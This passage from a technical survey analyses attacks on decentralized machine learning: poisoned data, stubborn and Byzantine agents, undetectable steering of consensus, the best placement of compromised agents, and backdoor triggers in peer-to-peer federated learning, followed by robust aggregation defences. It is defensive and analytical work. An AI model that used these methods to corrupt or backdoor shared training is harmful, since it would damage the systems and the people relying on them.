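The damage therefore depends on the corrupted agent's influence weight, the size and direction of the change in its gradient, and the curvature of all the agents' losses. The factor H⁻¹ makes the model most vulnerable in flat directions. The same g moves the model ten times as far where the curvature is 0.1 as where it is 1. Neural networks often have directions with almost no curvature, and there the approximation can fail because d is no longer small.

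The formula also gives the effect of a single bad example. If agent k holds N_k examples and someone alters one of them, the agent's average gradient changes by 1/N_k times the difference between the new and the old example's gradient. If the three hospitals with breast scans had equal influence, one altered patient record would have a weight of 1/(3 × 272), or 1/816, in Zurich and 1/(3 × 651), or 1/1,953, in Dresden. An attacker with access to only a few records would therefore have more effect at the smaller hospital. If each hospital's influence is instead proportional to its number of patients, every record has the same weight, 1/1,225.

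The size of g also depends on the loss. With a squared loss, g grows without limit as the false data become more extreme. With the logistic loss, common in classification, one example's gradient is never larger than its feature vector, so a flipped label can do only limited harm. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy real networks lose to poisoned datasets.

### Position in the network

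With a doubly stochastic W, all agents have the same influence weight, so the effect on the average model doesn't depend on which agent an attacker corrupts. But when each agent takes the plain mean of its neighbourhood, itself included, its influence is proportional to its degree plus one. Suppose each agent i has weight d_i + 1. It divides this weight equally among the d_i + 1 models it averages, so each receives 1. Agent j then receives 1 from each of its d_j neighbours and 1 from itself, for a total of d_j + 1, the weight it started with.

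In a star of five agents, the hub has degree 4 and each leaf has degree 1. The hub's influence weight is 5/13, or about 0.38, and each leaf's is 2/13, or about 0.15. Corrupting the hub's data moves the common model two and a half times as far as the same change at a leaf. Metropolis weights give every agent an influence weight of 1/5, but each leaf then gives its own model a weight of 4/5 in every round. The spectral gap falls from 1/2 to 1/5, so the agents take longer to agree.

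Unequal influence hardly matters for random faults, because they are equally likely to hit any agent. The faulty agent's expected influence is therefore 1/n on every network. Pirani and colleagues stress that an attacker, unlike a random fault, can study the network and pick its target. Attackers gain the most from this choice on networks with a few highly connected hubs.

Palmieri and colleagues tested how much an agent's position matters for learning. They gave one agent the only examples of a class, without corrupting any data, and measured how fast the whole network learned to recognise that class. This speed depends on the same influence weights. Each agent held ten images of the handwritten digit 0, and one agent also held ten images of the digit 1. Every agent started from the same small neural network and took one gradient step per round with η = 0.01.

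In the main comparison, thirty agents formed a network with 56 links and a few hubs. When the images of the digit 1 were at a hub with 18 neighbours and an influence weight of 0.134, the network learned the class faster than a complete graph, where every agent has a weight of 0.033. When the images were at an agent with two neighbours and a weight of 0.021, the network learned the class more slowly than the complete graph. The mixing matrix was the same for both placements, so the speed of averaging cannot explain the difference between them.

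A second experiment compared complete graphs of 30 and 100 agents. The single agent's contribution should be about 3.4 times as large in the smaller network. Palmieri and colleagues stretched the smaller network's learning curve by this factor, after which it nearly matched the larger network's curve. They rightly call this exploratory, because their theory does not imply that learning time is inversely proportional to influence. Each result also comes from a single graph and a single draw of data. Still, the effects are in the direction expected from the influence weights, and a poisoned dataset would gain the same advantage from being at a hub as a rare class does.

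In their analysis of plain neighbourhood averaging, the weight of a class at agent k is π_k times the class's proportion in that agent's dataset, regardless of the dataset's size. Poisoning half of a hub's images therefore has the same effect whether the hub holds twenty images or twenty thousand.

The disagreement that remains immediately after averaging is at most ηGρ/(1 − ρ) in the long run, where ρ is one minus the spectral gap and G bounds the root-mean-square distance of the local gradients from their weighted average. For diffusion on the three-agent path with clean data, this bound equals the true disagreement, 0.41. With agent 1's data corrupted, the bound is 0.47 and the true disagreement is 0.20. The bound for an individual agent is looser the less influence the agent has. In the network with hubs, it is about 2.5 times as loose for the agent with two neighbours as for the hub.

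An agent's influence on the result can change even when no data changes. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) point out in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* that if a network alternates for long stretches between two mixing matrices with different influence weights, it will swing between two different optima without settling. Someone able to switch links on and off could exploit this without altering any data or messages. Agents that recompute Metropolis weights whenever the links change avoid the problem, because their influence weights are always equal.

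### One-time and persistent perturbations

Corrupted data affect the network in every round, but a transmission error or a brief intrusion may affect it only once, and the network then recovers. Suppose the three agents have settled and someone adds 9 to agent 1's model once. Under the consensus update, the effect on all models t rounds later is (W − ηI)^t applied to that change. Averaging spreads the change among the agents, while the gradient steps reduce its average by a fraction η in every round.

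The alternative is a smaller perturbation that recurs. Emiola, Njilla and Enyioha (2021), in *On Distributed Optimization in the Presence of Malicious Agents*, describe an attack in which an agent computes its update correctly but adds an attack vector to the result before every broadcast. Their bounds on the damage are unreliable, since one of them assumes that a distance is less than zero, but the effect is easy to calculate directly. If agent 1 adds e in each round, the effects of all past additions pile up, and their sum is

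e · [I + (W − ηI) + (W − ηI)² + …] = e · ((1 + η)I − W)⁻¹ = (e/η) R,

of which column 1 gives the long-run shift of each model. The following table compares the effects of the two perturbations on agent 3, two hops away, at η = 0.1.

| Round | Adding 9 once | Adding 0.9 every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1.73 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 2.08 |
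| Limit | 0 | 2.10 |

The limit of 2.10 equals the effect on agent 3 when agent 1's mean moves from 0 to 9. Moving the mean by 9 adds 9η = 0.9 to agent 1's update in every round, so for quadratic losses, poisoning the data this way is the same attack as adding a constant to the update. Because of the division by η, even small additions are dangerous when the step size is small. At η = 0.001, adding 0.9 per round would eventually move the average model by 300.

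Small steps also slow the recovery from a one-time change. With a step size of 1/t in round t, a change made in round 1,000 still has half its effect on the average model in round 2,000. Recovery depends on the loss having a single minimum. A neural network's loss can have many, so one large change may move the models into the region of a different minimum, where they will stay.

### Following one batch of data through the network

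In real training the losses are not quadratic and the gradients change from round to round, so nobody can write down R. In *DICE* (short for data influence cascade), Zhu and colleagues try to estimate the effect of a particular batch of data without it. They define the batch's true influence as the difference in loss on a test example z′ between the case where agent k trains on the batch in a given round and the case where it skips the batch. The definition covers the difference at agent k, at its neighbours one round later, at their neighbours after two rounds, and so on.

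To estimate this without rerunning the training, they follow the change from agent to agent. Let Δ be the change that the batch makes to agent k's model. Take a route from k through agent a to agent b. Along this route, the batch changes b's contribution to the global loss by about

q_b · w_ba · w_ak · ∇ℓ(x_b; z′) · (I − ηH_a) Δ.

In the expression, read from right to left, agent a's next gradient step turns Δ into (I − ηH_a)Δ, where H_a is the Hessian of the loss on the data that a uses in that step. The dot product with the test gradient converts the change in the model into a change in loss. The weights w_ak and w_ba are the fractions of the change that remain after the two averaging steps, and q_b is agent b's share in the global loss. A negative result means the batch lowered the loss. Each further hop adds one weight and one factor of the form I − ηH, and the full estimate sums over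 all routes up to a chosen length.

The influence of a batch depends on the data through Δ and its alignment with the test gradient, on the topology through the products of weights, and on the curvature through the factor I − ηH. This factor shrinks the change in strongly curved directions and barely changes it in flat ones. Its effect, summed over many rounds, produces the H⁻¹ in the formula for a persistent change.

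Averaging alone never removes a batch's influence, which fades only because later gradient steps counteract it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that influence decays exponentially with each hop, but this is true only of each route taken separately, and the number of routes grows with their length. The products of weights over all routes of t hops from k to i add up to the corresponding entry of W^t, which tends to π_k, not zero. From agent 1 to agent 3 on the path, this sum is 0.11 after two hops, 0.27 after five and 0.32 after ten.

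Zhu and colleagues tested the estimate by training small neural networks on three image datasets, with 16 or 32 agents on rings and on somewhat denser graphs. They removed a batch at one agent, measured the actual change in loss at that agent and its direct neighbours, and plotted this against the estimate, with 30 comparisons per plot. They report that the two agree closely on all three datasets and across several batch sizes, step sizes and lengths of training, with the closest agreement on the simpler datasets. They give no correlation coefficient, so readers have to judge the match partly by eye from the plots.

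A bigger limitation is that these comparisons cover only one hop. They therefore do not test the curvature factor, which first appears at the second hop, or the claim about influence at a distance. In a further demonstration, the same batch had much higher estimated influence when placed at agents to which others give large weights. This was bound to happen, because the estimate contains those weights as a factor. For practical use, Zhu and colleagues recommend the one-hop version, which needs no Hessians and which an agent can compute from what its neighbours send it.

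### An agent that never updates

An agent with poisoned data still averages, so its neighbours hold it back. On the path, the corrupted agent 1 wants to be at 9 but settles at 6.48. Now suppose that agent 1 ignores both its data and its neighbours and broadcasts the same number s in every round. At rest, agents 2 and 3 must satisfy

x_2 = (s + x_2 + x_3)/3 − η(x_2 − m_2),
x_3 = (x_2 + 2x_3)/3 − η(x_3 − m_3).

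Solving these equations gives s a share of (1 + 3η)/(1 + 9η + 9η²) in agent 2's model and 1/(1 + 9η + 9η²) in agent 3's. At η = 0.1, the shares are 0.653 and 0.503. With s = 9, the two regular agents end at 7.37 and 7.06, whereas poisoned data with mean 9 brought them only to 5.73 and 5.79. Diffusion does slightly worse here, with shares of 0.702 and 0.526.

The gap between the two attacks widens as the step size falls:

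| Step size η | Shares of changed data at agents 2 and 3 | Shares of a fixed value at agents 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.303 and 0.233 | 0.653 and 0.503 |
| 0.01 | 0.330 and 0.320 | 0.944 and 0.917 |
| 0.001 | 0.333 and 0.332 | 0.994 and 0.991 |
| Towards 0 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1 and 1 |

Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if an adversarial agent keeps its value fixed at s, all regular agents converge to s. This holds on any network where a chain of links leads from the adversarial agent to every other agent, provided that the step sizes shrink towards zero. The number of regular agents, their data and their starting values make no difference. In Sundaram and Gharesifard's version of the algorithm, each agent takes its gradient at the average of its neighbours' models, but the argument does not depend on this.

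The proof treats the adversary as an agent that gives its own value, s, a weight of 1. Its row in the mixing matrix then has a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the influence weights π of the altered matrix are 1 for the adversary and 0 for everyone else. The π-weighted average of all models is therefore s. With bounded gradients and vanishing step sizes η, all models approach this average. They do so because the gradient steps that pull regular agents toward their own data and create disagreement shrink with η, while the averaging that pulls them toward s keeps its full strength.

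Shrinking the step size over time is the classical way to bring the agents to the exact optimum when all of them are honest, but it also gives a single stubborn agent complete control. With a constant step size, the regular agents keep some resistance. On a long line, the effect of a fixed value then falls by 42% per hop at η = 0.1, the same rate as for changed data.

The adversary's position affects how fast and how far it pulls the other agents toward s. On the three-agent path, averaging alone closes about 13% of the remaining distance to s per round. On a line of thirty agents with the adversary at one end, reducing the distance by a factor of e takes about 1,060 rounds, roughly four times as long as thirty honest agents need to reduce their disagreement by the same factor. In the five-agent star with plain neighbourhood averaging and η = 0.1, a lying hub pulls every leaf 83% of the way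 to s, while a lying leaf pulls the hub 50% of the way and the other leaves 42%. As η goes to zero, all three of the star's percentages approach 100%, so in the limit a lying leaf has as much control as a lying hub.

The adversary in these examples sends every neighbor the same value, but a Byzantine agent can send them different values. If agent 2, in the middle of the path, reports its model as 0 to agent 1 and as 9 to agent 3, then at η = 0.1 agents 1 and 3 settle at 0 and 8.31 and never agree. Neither can detect the problem from the messages it receives.

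### Steering that looks honest

Sundaram and Gharesifard accept that some mechanism might detect an adversary whose value never changes. Their second result covers any algorithm that is guaranteed to find the minimum of the global loss when all agents are honest and their losses may be any convex functions with bounded gradients. Under such an algorithm, a single adversary can make all agents converge to any value it chooses, and no examination of its messages will expose it.

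The proof relies only on the algorithm's guarantee of finding the global minimum of the sum of the losses when all agents are honest. The adversary picks a target, adds up the other agents' gradients there, and invents a convex loss whose gradient at that point is the negative of this sum. The gradients of all the losses then cancel at the target, which makes it the global minimum. The adversary follows the algorithm as if the invented loss were its own, so it sends the same messages as an honest agent with that loss would. The algorithm must therefore converge to the target.

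On the path, suppose that agent 1 wants everyone at 20. The gradients of agents 2 and 3 at 20 are 17 and 14, so agent 1 needs a gradient of −31 there. A quadratic loss with mean 51 has this gradient, and indeed the average of 51, 3 and 6 is 20. (To satisfy the theorem's condition of bounded gradients, the agents would have to flatten their losses far from their minima, which changes nothing at the target.)

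The result covers gradient tracking, consensus ADMM and any future method with the same guarantee. It also applies to data poisoning, because the adversary follows the algorithm and misreports only its data. Someone who can write to the agent's dataset could produce the same outcome without the agent's knowledge, if some dataset produces the required loss.

The theorem is weakest as a guide to practice in that proviso, which assumes that the adversary knows the other agents' gradients at the target and that any loss it claims will be believed. Suppose instead that every agent's loss must have the form |x − a|, with a chosen by the agent. The slope then never exceeds 1 in size, and the global optimum is the median of the three values. If the honest values are 3 and 6, the optimum stays between them whatever value agent 1 claims, because beyond 6 the two honest slopes add up to 2 and agent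 1 can offset only half of that.

Without such a restriction, no method can both guarantee optimality and resist a single lying agent. Methods that discard extreme messages gain some resistance by giving up that guarantee, so they must sometimes miss the true optimum even when every agent is honest.

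## Poisoned training data and the position of the poisoned agent

An agent with poisoned data follows the algorithm correctly, but its neighbours still take in part of the resulting error and pass it on. The harm depends on how far the false examples can shift the agent's gradient and on the agent's position in the network.

### How the loss limits a false example

In linear regression, an example has features a and a numerical label y, and the squared loss is ½(x·a − y)², with gradient (x·a − y)a. Changing the label from y to y′ changes the gradient by (y − y′)a, which grows without limit as y′ does. If someone enters a tumour's size as 900 mm instead of 9 mm, the gradient changes 99 times as much as if they had entered 18 mm. False features can do more damage, because a appears twice in the gradient, which can therefore grow with the square of a.

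In softmax regression, the standard linear method for choosing among several classes, a false label can by contrast change the gradient by only a limited amount for a given input a. The model has one set of parameters x_c for each class c and converts the scores x_c·a into probabilities p_c that sum to one. The loss is −log p_y, where y is the labelled class. The gradient for class c is (p_c − 1)a if c is the labelled class and p_c a otherwise. Because the probabilities are nonnegative and sum to one, the full gradient has length at most √2 ‖a‖. Changing the label changes the gradient by exactly √2 ‖a‖, whatever the current parameters. For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, ‖a‖ is at most 28, so one false label changes the gradient by at most about 40.

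This limit disappears if the attacker can also write features of any size, so an agent should check that its inputs lie in the permitted range. The limit also bounds the change in the model only if the losses have enough curvature. If the π-weighted loss has curvature of at least μ in every direction and the false data change agent k's gradient by at most G, the common optimum moves by at most π_k G/μ, where π_k is the agent's influence weight.

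Poisoned data can do harm even when its effect on the estimate is bounded. Suppose three agents with equal influence use the logistic loss to estimate a single number, the probability that a scan is malignant. The optimum is the average of the agents' shares of malignant labels. If the share is 30% at each agent and an attacker labels all of agent 1's scans malignant, the estimate rises to (100 + 30 + 30)/3, or about 53%, the highest value that changing agent 1's labels can produce. A classifier that picks the more likely class would then switch from calling every scan benign to calling every scan malignant.

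All of this holds for any method that minimizes the weighted loss, including gradient tracking and consensus ADMM, not only for plain averaging of models.

### A game between a learner and an attacker

Much of the early work on poisoning in consensus-based learning used support vector machines, a standard method of classification before neural networks displaced it for most image tasks. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines*, developed a model that they had first presented in 2015. Each example has features a and a label y of +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of x·a + b. Its hinge loss is

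[1 − y(x·a + b)]₊,

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Examples on the correct side of the boundary with enough room to spare cost nothing, and for the rest the loss grows linearly. The slope in x is never longer than a, so here too bounded features give bounded gradients.

With n agents, the learner chooses all the x_k and b_k to minimise

½ Σ_k ‖x_k‖² + nC Σ_k Σ_j [1 − y_kj(x_k·a_kj + b_k)]₊,

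subject to the constraints that neighbours have equal x and equal b. The index j runs over agent k's examples, the first term favours a wide margin between the classes, and C sets the price of errors. On a connected graph, the constraints force all agents to use the same classifier.

The attacker controls n_a agents and knows all the data, the algorithm and the network. It does not change the labels, but it replaces a_kj by a_kj − v_kj, subject to Σ_j ‖v_kj‖² ≤ ε² at each attacked agent. It tries to raise the learner's objective and incurs a penalty C_a for each number it alters. The penalty does not depend on the classifier, so the learner can ignore it, and the problem becomes a zero-sum game in which the learner minimises and the attacker maximises the same quantity. Zhang and Zhu look for a saddle point, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

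Shifting an example by v changes its score by x·v, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the score changes. The loss rises at this maximum rate for an example that the classifier already gets wrong, so the attacker can use its whole budget on one such example per agent. The attack then adds n_a C x_k·v_k to the objective for each attacked agent, where v_k is a single vector of length at most ε. Apart from the attacker's costs, the worst choice of v_k adds n_a Cε‖x_k‖, which acts as an extra penalty on large x_k.

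Zhang and Zhu solve the game with consensus ADMM, after replacing the penalty on each altered number with a penalty on the total size of the changes. In each round, every attacked agent computes the worst v_k for its current model, and then all agents run one ordinary ADMM round against these vectors. The convergence proof is sound for a fixed attack. When the attack and response alternate, the proof relies mainly on the existence of a saddle point. That isn't enough to guarantee convergence, because players who each respond to the other's last move can circle a saddle point forever.

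### Testing the claims about network shape

Zhang and Zhu ran the algorithm on artificial points in a plane, on spam e-mails, and on handwritten 2s and 9s from MNIST. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the agents misclassified, averaged over 20 draws of the data. Without an attack, the agents misclassified about 8.5% of the artificial points and 14–15% of the digits.

| Network | Attacked agents | Artificial points | Digits |
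|---|---|---|---|
| One machine with all the data | All | 41.7 | 44.3 |
| 3 agents, all linked | All | 42.2 | 45.3 |
| 6 agents, all linked | All | 43.6 | 46.3 |
| 6 agents, two neighbours each | All | 44.2 | 46.9 |
| Star of 6 | Hub | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| Star of 6 | One leaf | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Line of 6 | One inner agent | 36.0 | 43.4 |
| Line of 6 | One end agent | 28.1 | 33.5 |

They conclude from these results that networks with fewer agents, more links per agent and evenly spread links are safer, and that an agent with few neighbours is safer than one with many. The spam results for the star and line networks are consistent with these conclusions.

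The claim about size is doubtful. When the attacker controlled every agent, Zhang and Zhu fixed the sum of the ε² to make the attacker equally strong in every network. But the damage depends on the sum of the ε, not of their squares. Splitting a fixed sum of squares among n agents makes the sum of the ε grow as √n, so the attacker of six agents was about 1.4 times as strong as the attacker of three. The differences in error are also small, and all the errors in this comparison are close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

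The position of the poisoned agent has a much larger effect, although the game does not predict it. At the saddle point all agents have the same x and b, so the objective does not depend on which agents are linked. With equal budgets, attacking the hub or a leaf should therefore lead to the same solution.

The very large budgets may explain the discrepancy. In the star and the line, ε was 10,000 for the artificial points, whose two classes have centres less than 3 apart. Against this attacker, the learner's best response is to shrink both components of x to 0.01, the level at which further attack no longer benefits the attacker. The scores of the two centres then differ by only 0.04. If the classes are equally large, any b between about −0.9 and 0.9 gives the same loss, although some of these values separate the classes well and others assign every point to one class. The saddle point therefore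 does not determine the error rate. The differences between hub and leaf probably come from the path the iterations took and from the stopping rule, which checked whether the error rate had settled but not whether the agents agreed.

Under plain neighbourhood averaging, however, well-connected agents have larger influence weights. The advice to protect hubs is therefore right for that method, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

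Their last claim is that agents with more samples are safer. In a fully linked network of three, doubling the attacked agent's samples from 50 to 100 cut the error on the digits from 36.1% to 31.5%. The extra samples also cut the error without an attack, from 18.5% to 15.7%, so more than half of the gain came from having more data. The rest is plausible because the attacker's budget stayed the same while the number of clean examples grew. In the exact game, though, extra samples at any other agent would help just as much, since the learner's objective adds up the errors of all examples in the network.

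### Where an attacker would place its agents

Later studies of position use neural networks. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues asked which agents an attacker should choose if it can compromise several in *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks* (2023), and extended the work in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025). The agents learn to classify Fashion-MNIST clothing images using a form of gradient tracking in which each agent takes a plain average of the models it receives.

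The compromised agents shift every pixel of their training images by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, then train on the altered images. They also ignore their neighbours' models, so the attack goes beyond data poisoning. They resemble the stubborn agent that never averages, except that their models keep changing. The changes to the images are large. In one experiment ε ranged from 50 to 1,000, while ordinary unscaled pixel values range from 0 to 255.

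The two studies compare these placements:

- random choice
- the agents with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores
- a spread-out placement, which draws a group of nearby agents around every candidate and keeps choosing the candidate whose group overlaps least with those already chosen
- in the 2025 study only, a hybrid that starts from the spread-out placement and sometimes moves an agent to its most central neighbour.

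The tests used several kinds of random graph. In a geometric graph, agents sit at random points in a square and link to other agents within a certain radius, like radios with limited range. In a preferential attachment graph, new agents tend to link to agents that already have many links, which produces hubs. The next table shows the honest agents' final accuracy with 25 agents, five of them compromised, and similar data at every agent. Lower accuracy means a more damaging attack, and guessing would give 10%.

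| Placement | Geometric, 2023 | Geometric, 2025 | Preferential attachment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.3% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Most central | 34.8% | 34.3% | 19.3% |
| Spread out | 19.6% | 20.6% | slightly above hybrid |
| Hybrid | – | 19.9% | 20.4% |

On geometric graphs, the most central agents were clearly a poor choice of agents to poison. The advantage of deliberately spreading out the poisoned agents over choosing them at random is less certain, because it was only 0.8 points in the 2025 study, and results for the same placement differ by about that much between the two studies. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, where every pair of agents has the same chance of a link, all the placements did similar damage because most agents have similar positions.

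Compromised agents can have more effect when spread out than when grouped in the centre, as the line of thirty agents shows. Suppose a compromised agent sends a fixed value, the regular agents use the consensus update with η = 0.01, and their data stay the same. One such agent in the middle pulls the regular agents an average of 36% of the way to its value, compared with 18% from an end. Adding a second compromised agent beside the first raises the average only to 37%, because both pull on the same neighbours and the ends of the line are as far away as before. Placing the two at positions 8 and 23 instead raises the average to 64%.

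The two agents in the middle of the line also have the two highest eigenvector centralities. Agents with high centrality tend to be close together, because high-scoring neighbours raise an agent's own score. In a geometric graph, the top scorers may all lie in one crowded corner of the square. In a graph with hubs, overlap matters less because distances are short and a hub is directly connected to much of the network.

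The same reasoning fits the results for a single attacker. In the 2023 study, compromising a central agent in a geometric network of ten beat the spread-out method by about 20%. With only one agent to place, the spread-out method picks at random.

That 20% is a relative figure. Piaseczny and colleagues add up the accuracy lost in every round after the attack begins and compare the totals between placements. Their headline figure of 66.5%, for a geometric network of 100 agents with five compromised, is also relative to the next-best placement. In the 2025 study, one such figure reaches 678.6%, mostly because the next-best placement did so little damage in that case.

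The ranking of placements depends on the network. On preferential attachment graphs of medium density, random placement did the most damage. It also gave the lowest final accuracy on sparse preferential attachment graphs when at least 15% of agents and 5% of links failed after the attacker had chosen. When each agent held images of only a few classes, the gaps between placements mostly narrowed.

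Piaseczny and colleagues also offer a proof that central positions are not generally optimal. The proof assumes that links run both ways and that every agent has the same number of links. In a connected graph of this kind, all agents have the same eigenvector centrality, so the proof cannot compare central positions with others. Only the experiments and the argument about overlap support the claim.

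### Backdoors

Poisoning that ruins accuracy is easy to notice, but a backdoor is harder to find because the model makes mistakes only on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small bright patch in the corner of an image. Tests on ordinary images therefore don't reveal it. To create the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and labels them all with a target class.

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, tested this on networks whose agents take a plain average of the updates they exchange. In the main experiments, each agent held 5,200 images of handwritten digits, and three of the 60 agents were compromised. Half of each compromised agent's images carried the trigger and the label 2. The compromised agents also multiplied their updates by 10 before sending them. A plain average has no defence against this, since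 each multiplied update counts as much as ten ordinary ones. The results therefore reflect this scaling as well as the poisoned data, and the placement studies also measured more than data poisoning.

Syros and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model assigns a triggered image to the target class. Once the models classified 97% of clean images correctly, the attack succeeded on nearly all triggered images, wherever the three agents were in the network. Position mattered earlier in training, when accuracy on clean images was between 90% and 93%. At that stage, agents chosen for their number of links or similar measures were generally about twice as successful as randomly chosen ones. An attacker who could see only 20% of the network eventually reached 98% success, compared with 99% for one who could see all of it. Northeastern University's *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated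 Learning*, a notice about the research, gives a success rate of only 42% for the same share of attackers, so the success rate depends heavily on the set-up and on when it is measured.

The formula for the response to poisoned data suggests why the poisoned agent's position affected the speed of the attack but had little effect on its final success. Suppose one parameter responds only to the trigger, such as the weight on a corner pixel that is black in every clean image. The regular agents' gradients in this parameter are zero, so their data do not counteract the attack. If the poisoned agent's loss is ½(x − 9)², the weighted loss in this parameter is π_k · ½(x − 9)², which has its minimum at 9 for any positive π_k. The influence weight π_k affects only the speed, since each round closes a fraction of about ηπ_k of the remaining distance. In a real neural network, the same parameters also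 process clean images, so the separation is less complete. Even so, a rare class behaved in much the same way in the experiments of Palmieri and colleagues, where it spread faster from a hub.

Syros and colleagues report that networks with hubs were the most vulnerable. This may be partly because their hub network had more links for the backdoor to travel along. It had 576, compared with 360 in the small-world network, in which agents have similar numbers of neighbours, and 166 in the random network. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of colour photographs, with 30 agents and three attackers, the backdoor's success rate approached 100% on all three kinds of network after about 100 rounds. Accuracy on clean images eventually reached about 70%.

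They then tried several defences on the small-world network with six compromised agents. Dropping the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging did not stop the attack, probably because many agents had more than one attacker among their neighbours. They also tried clipping, which shortens any update longer than a set limit. A single limit of 0.25 for all updates cut the attack's success rate to 40% but made the models much less accurate. A limit of 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for the agent's own worked best. After 200 rounds with these limits, the attack never succeeded, and the models classified 96% of clean images correctly.

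The second limit works by making every agent rely mostly on itself. This does little harm when each agent has 5,200 images covering all ten digits, because it could probably learn the task fairly well alone. In a test where agents held different mixtures of digits, the defence still stopped the backdoor but slowed learning further. An agent with few examples of its own, such as the Zurich hospital with its 69 malignant cases, would lose more by relying less on its neighbours.

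## Aggregation rules that resist false messages

A weighted average puts no limit on how far a single message can move the result, so one agent that keeps repeating a fixed value can pull a whole network towards it. A robust aggregator replaces the weighted average with a rule that limits the effect of outlying messages. The common rules discard suspicious messages or scale them down, without knowing which messages are false.

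### Five values, one of them false

Suppose a regular agent holds the value 2. It receives 1, 3 and 4 from regular neighbours and 100 from a Byzantine one. The mean of the four regular values is 2.5, but including the Byzantine value raises it to 22.

If the agent drops the highest and the lowest value before averaging, it gets (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. It can also limit how far each value differs from its own value of 2, clipping the differences to at most 2. The differences are then −1, 0, 1, 2 and 2, and adding their mean to 2 gives 2.8. Or it can remove 100, the value farthest from the mean, and average the rest to get 2.5.

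Removal looks best when the false value is 100, but an attacker who knows the rule would not send that value. The last column of the table gives the results for a false value of 4.9.

| Rule | False value 100 | False value 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 22 | 2.98 |
| Drop the highest and lowest | 3 | 3 |
| Clip at distance 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Remove the value farthest from the mean | 2.5 | 3.48 |

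If the false value is 4.9, the mean of all five values is 2.98, and the honest value 1 is slightly farther from that mean than 4.9 is. The agent therefore removes the honest value and is worse off than with no defence. A rule has to be judged by the most damaging false value it lets through, which is often a moderate one.

### Trimming

The best-studied trimming rule is W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced, which Heath LeBlanc and colleagues published in 2013. It assumes that every regular agent has at most f Byzantine neighbours and that the agents know f. In each round, as Pirani and colleagues describe it, agent i does the following:

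1. It ranks the values it has received.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own, using positive weights that sum to one.

If K_i(t) is the set of agents whose values agent i keeps, itself included, the update is

x_i(t+1) = Σ_{j in K_i(t)} w_ij(t) x_j(t).

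The agent may well keep a false value, but that value is harmless. Suppose it is higher than the agent's own. The agent has then discarded f values at least as high. At most f neighbours are Byzantine, and one of them sent the kept value, so at least one discarded value came from a regular agent. Every value the agent keeps therefore lies within the range of the regular agents' values, and no attack can widen that range.

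Agents following these rules also discard honest messages. On the three-agent path with values 0, 3 and 6 and f = 1, the middle agent discards both neighbours' values and each end agent discards its only neighbour's, so no agent changes its value even though every message is honest.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean treats each parameter of a model separately. Agent i sorts the d_i + 1 values of that parameter, including its own, drops the f highest and f lowest, and takes the mean of the remaining d_i + 1 − 2f. Sorting takes on the order of d_i log d_i operations per parameter, which is modest. However, the resulting model can be unlike any of the originals. Suppose three honest models have parameters (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With f = 1, the trimmed mean is (0, 0, 0), although the parameters sum to one in each of the three models and in any weighted average of them. Trimming keeps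 each parameter within the range of the honest values, so the result lies in a box around the honest models, but it can fall outside their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages.

Staying within the convex hull of the honest models is possible but impractical because it requires too many neighbours. According to Pirani and colleagues, an agent that receives n models with p parameters each, up to f of them false, can be sure of finding a point in this hull only if n is at least (f + 1)(p + 1). With one attacker and a million parameters, the agent would need about two million neighbours.

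Trimming also wastes data when there is no attack. If honest values are normally distributed around the true value, the median of a large sample is only as accurate as the mean of a sample about 64% as large. Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*, reduce this loss by using the median only as a starting point. Each agent computes the median and the typical distance of values from it, then gives less weight to values farther from the median and none to those beyond a certain distance. It then takes the weighted mean and repeats the weighting around that mean. This rule can tolerate nearly 50% false values and is almost as accurate as the mean when there are none.

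They tested it on a linear model with ten parameters, using 32 agents all linked to one another. Without attackers, it performed about as well as averaging, and it kept its accuracy under attack. However, the attackers added the same constant, between 10 and 10,000, to every parameter, while the data had a noise variance of 0.01. Such messages are easy to recognise, so the test gives little evidence about lies the size of the 4.9 in the example.

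### Clipping and removal

ClippedGossip, which Lie He and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps every message but shortens the long ones. In the notation used here, the version that Gaucher and colleagues describe is

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij Clip(x_j(t) − x_i(t); τ_i), with Clip(z; τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖).

With clipping, a false message from agent j can move agent i by at most w_ij τ_i in a round. Clipping takes less computation than sorting every parameter because agent i needs only one distance per neighbour. Choosing τ_i is difficult.

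On the three-agent path, whether a clipping threshold τ helps depends on the step size η. Agent 1 sends the fixed value 9, while agents 2 and 3 have data with means 3 and 6. At η = 0.1, the consensus update without clipping takes agents 2 and 3 to 7.37 and 7.06. If both clip at τ = 0.5, they settle at 5.25 and 5.42, much closer to the 4.30 and 4.70 they would reach without agent 1. At η = 0.01, the same threshold has no effect. The gradient steps are so weak that the two agents drift to 8.75 and 8.67, where agent 1's message is within 0.5 of agent 2's model and nothing is clipped. A useful threshold therefore has to shrink as the agents' models come closer together.

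He and colleagues' theory uses such a threshold. Let b_i be the total weight of agent i's Byzantine neighbours. Leaving out the averaging over gradient noise, the threshold is

τ_i = √[(1/b_i) Σ_{honest j} w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖²].

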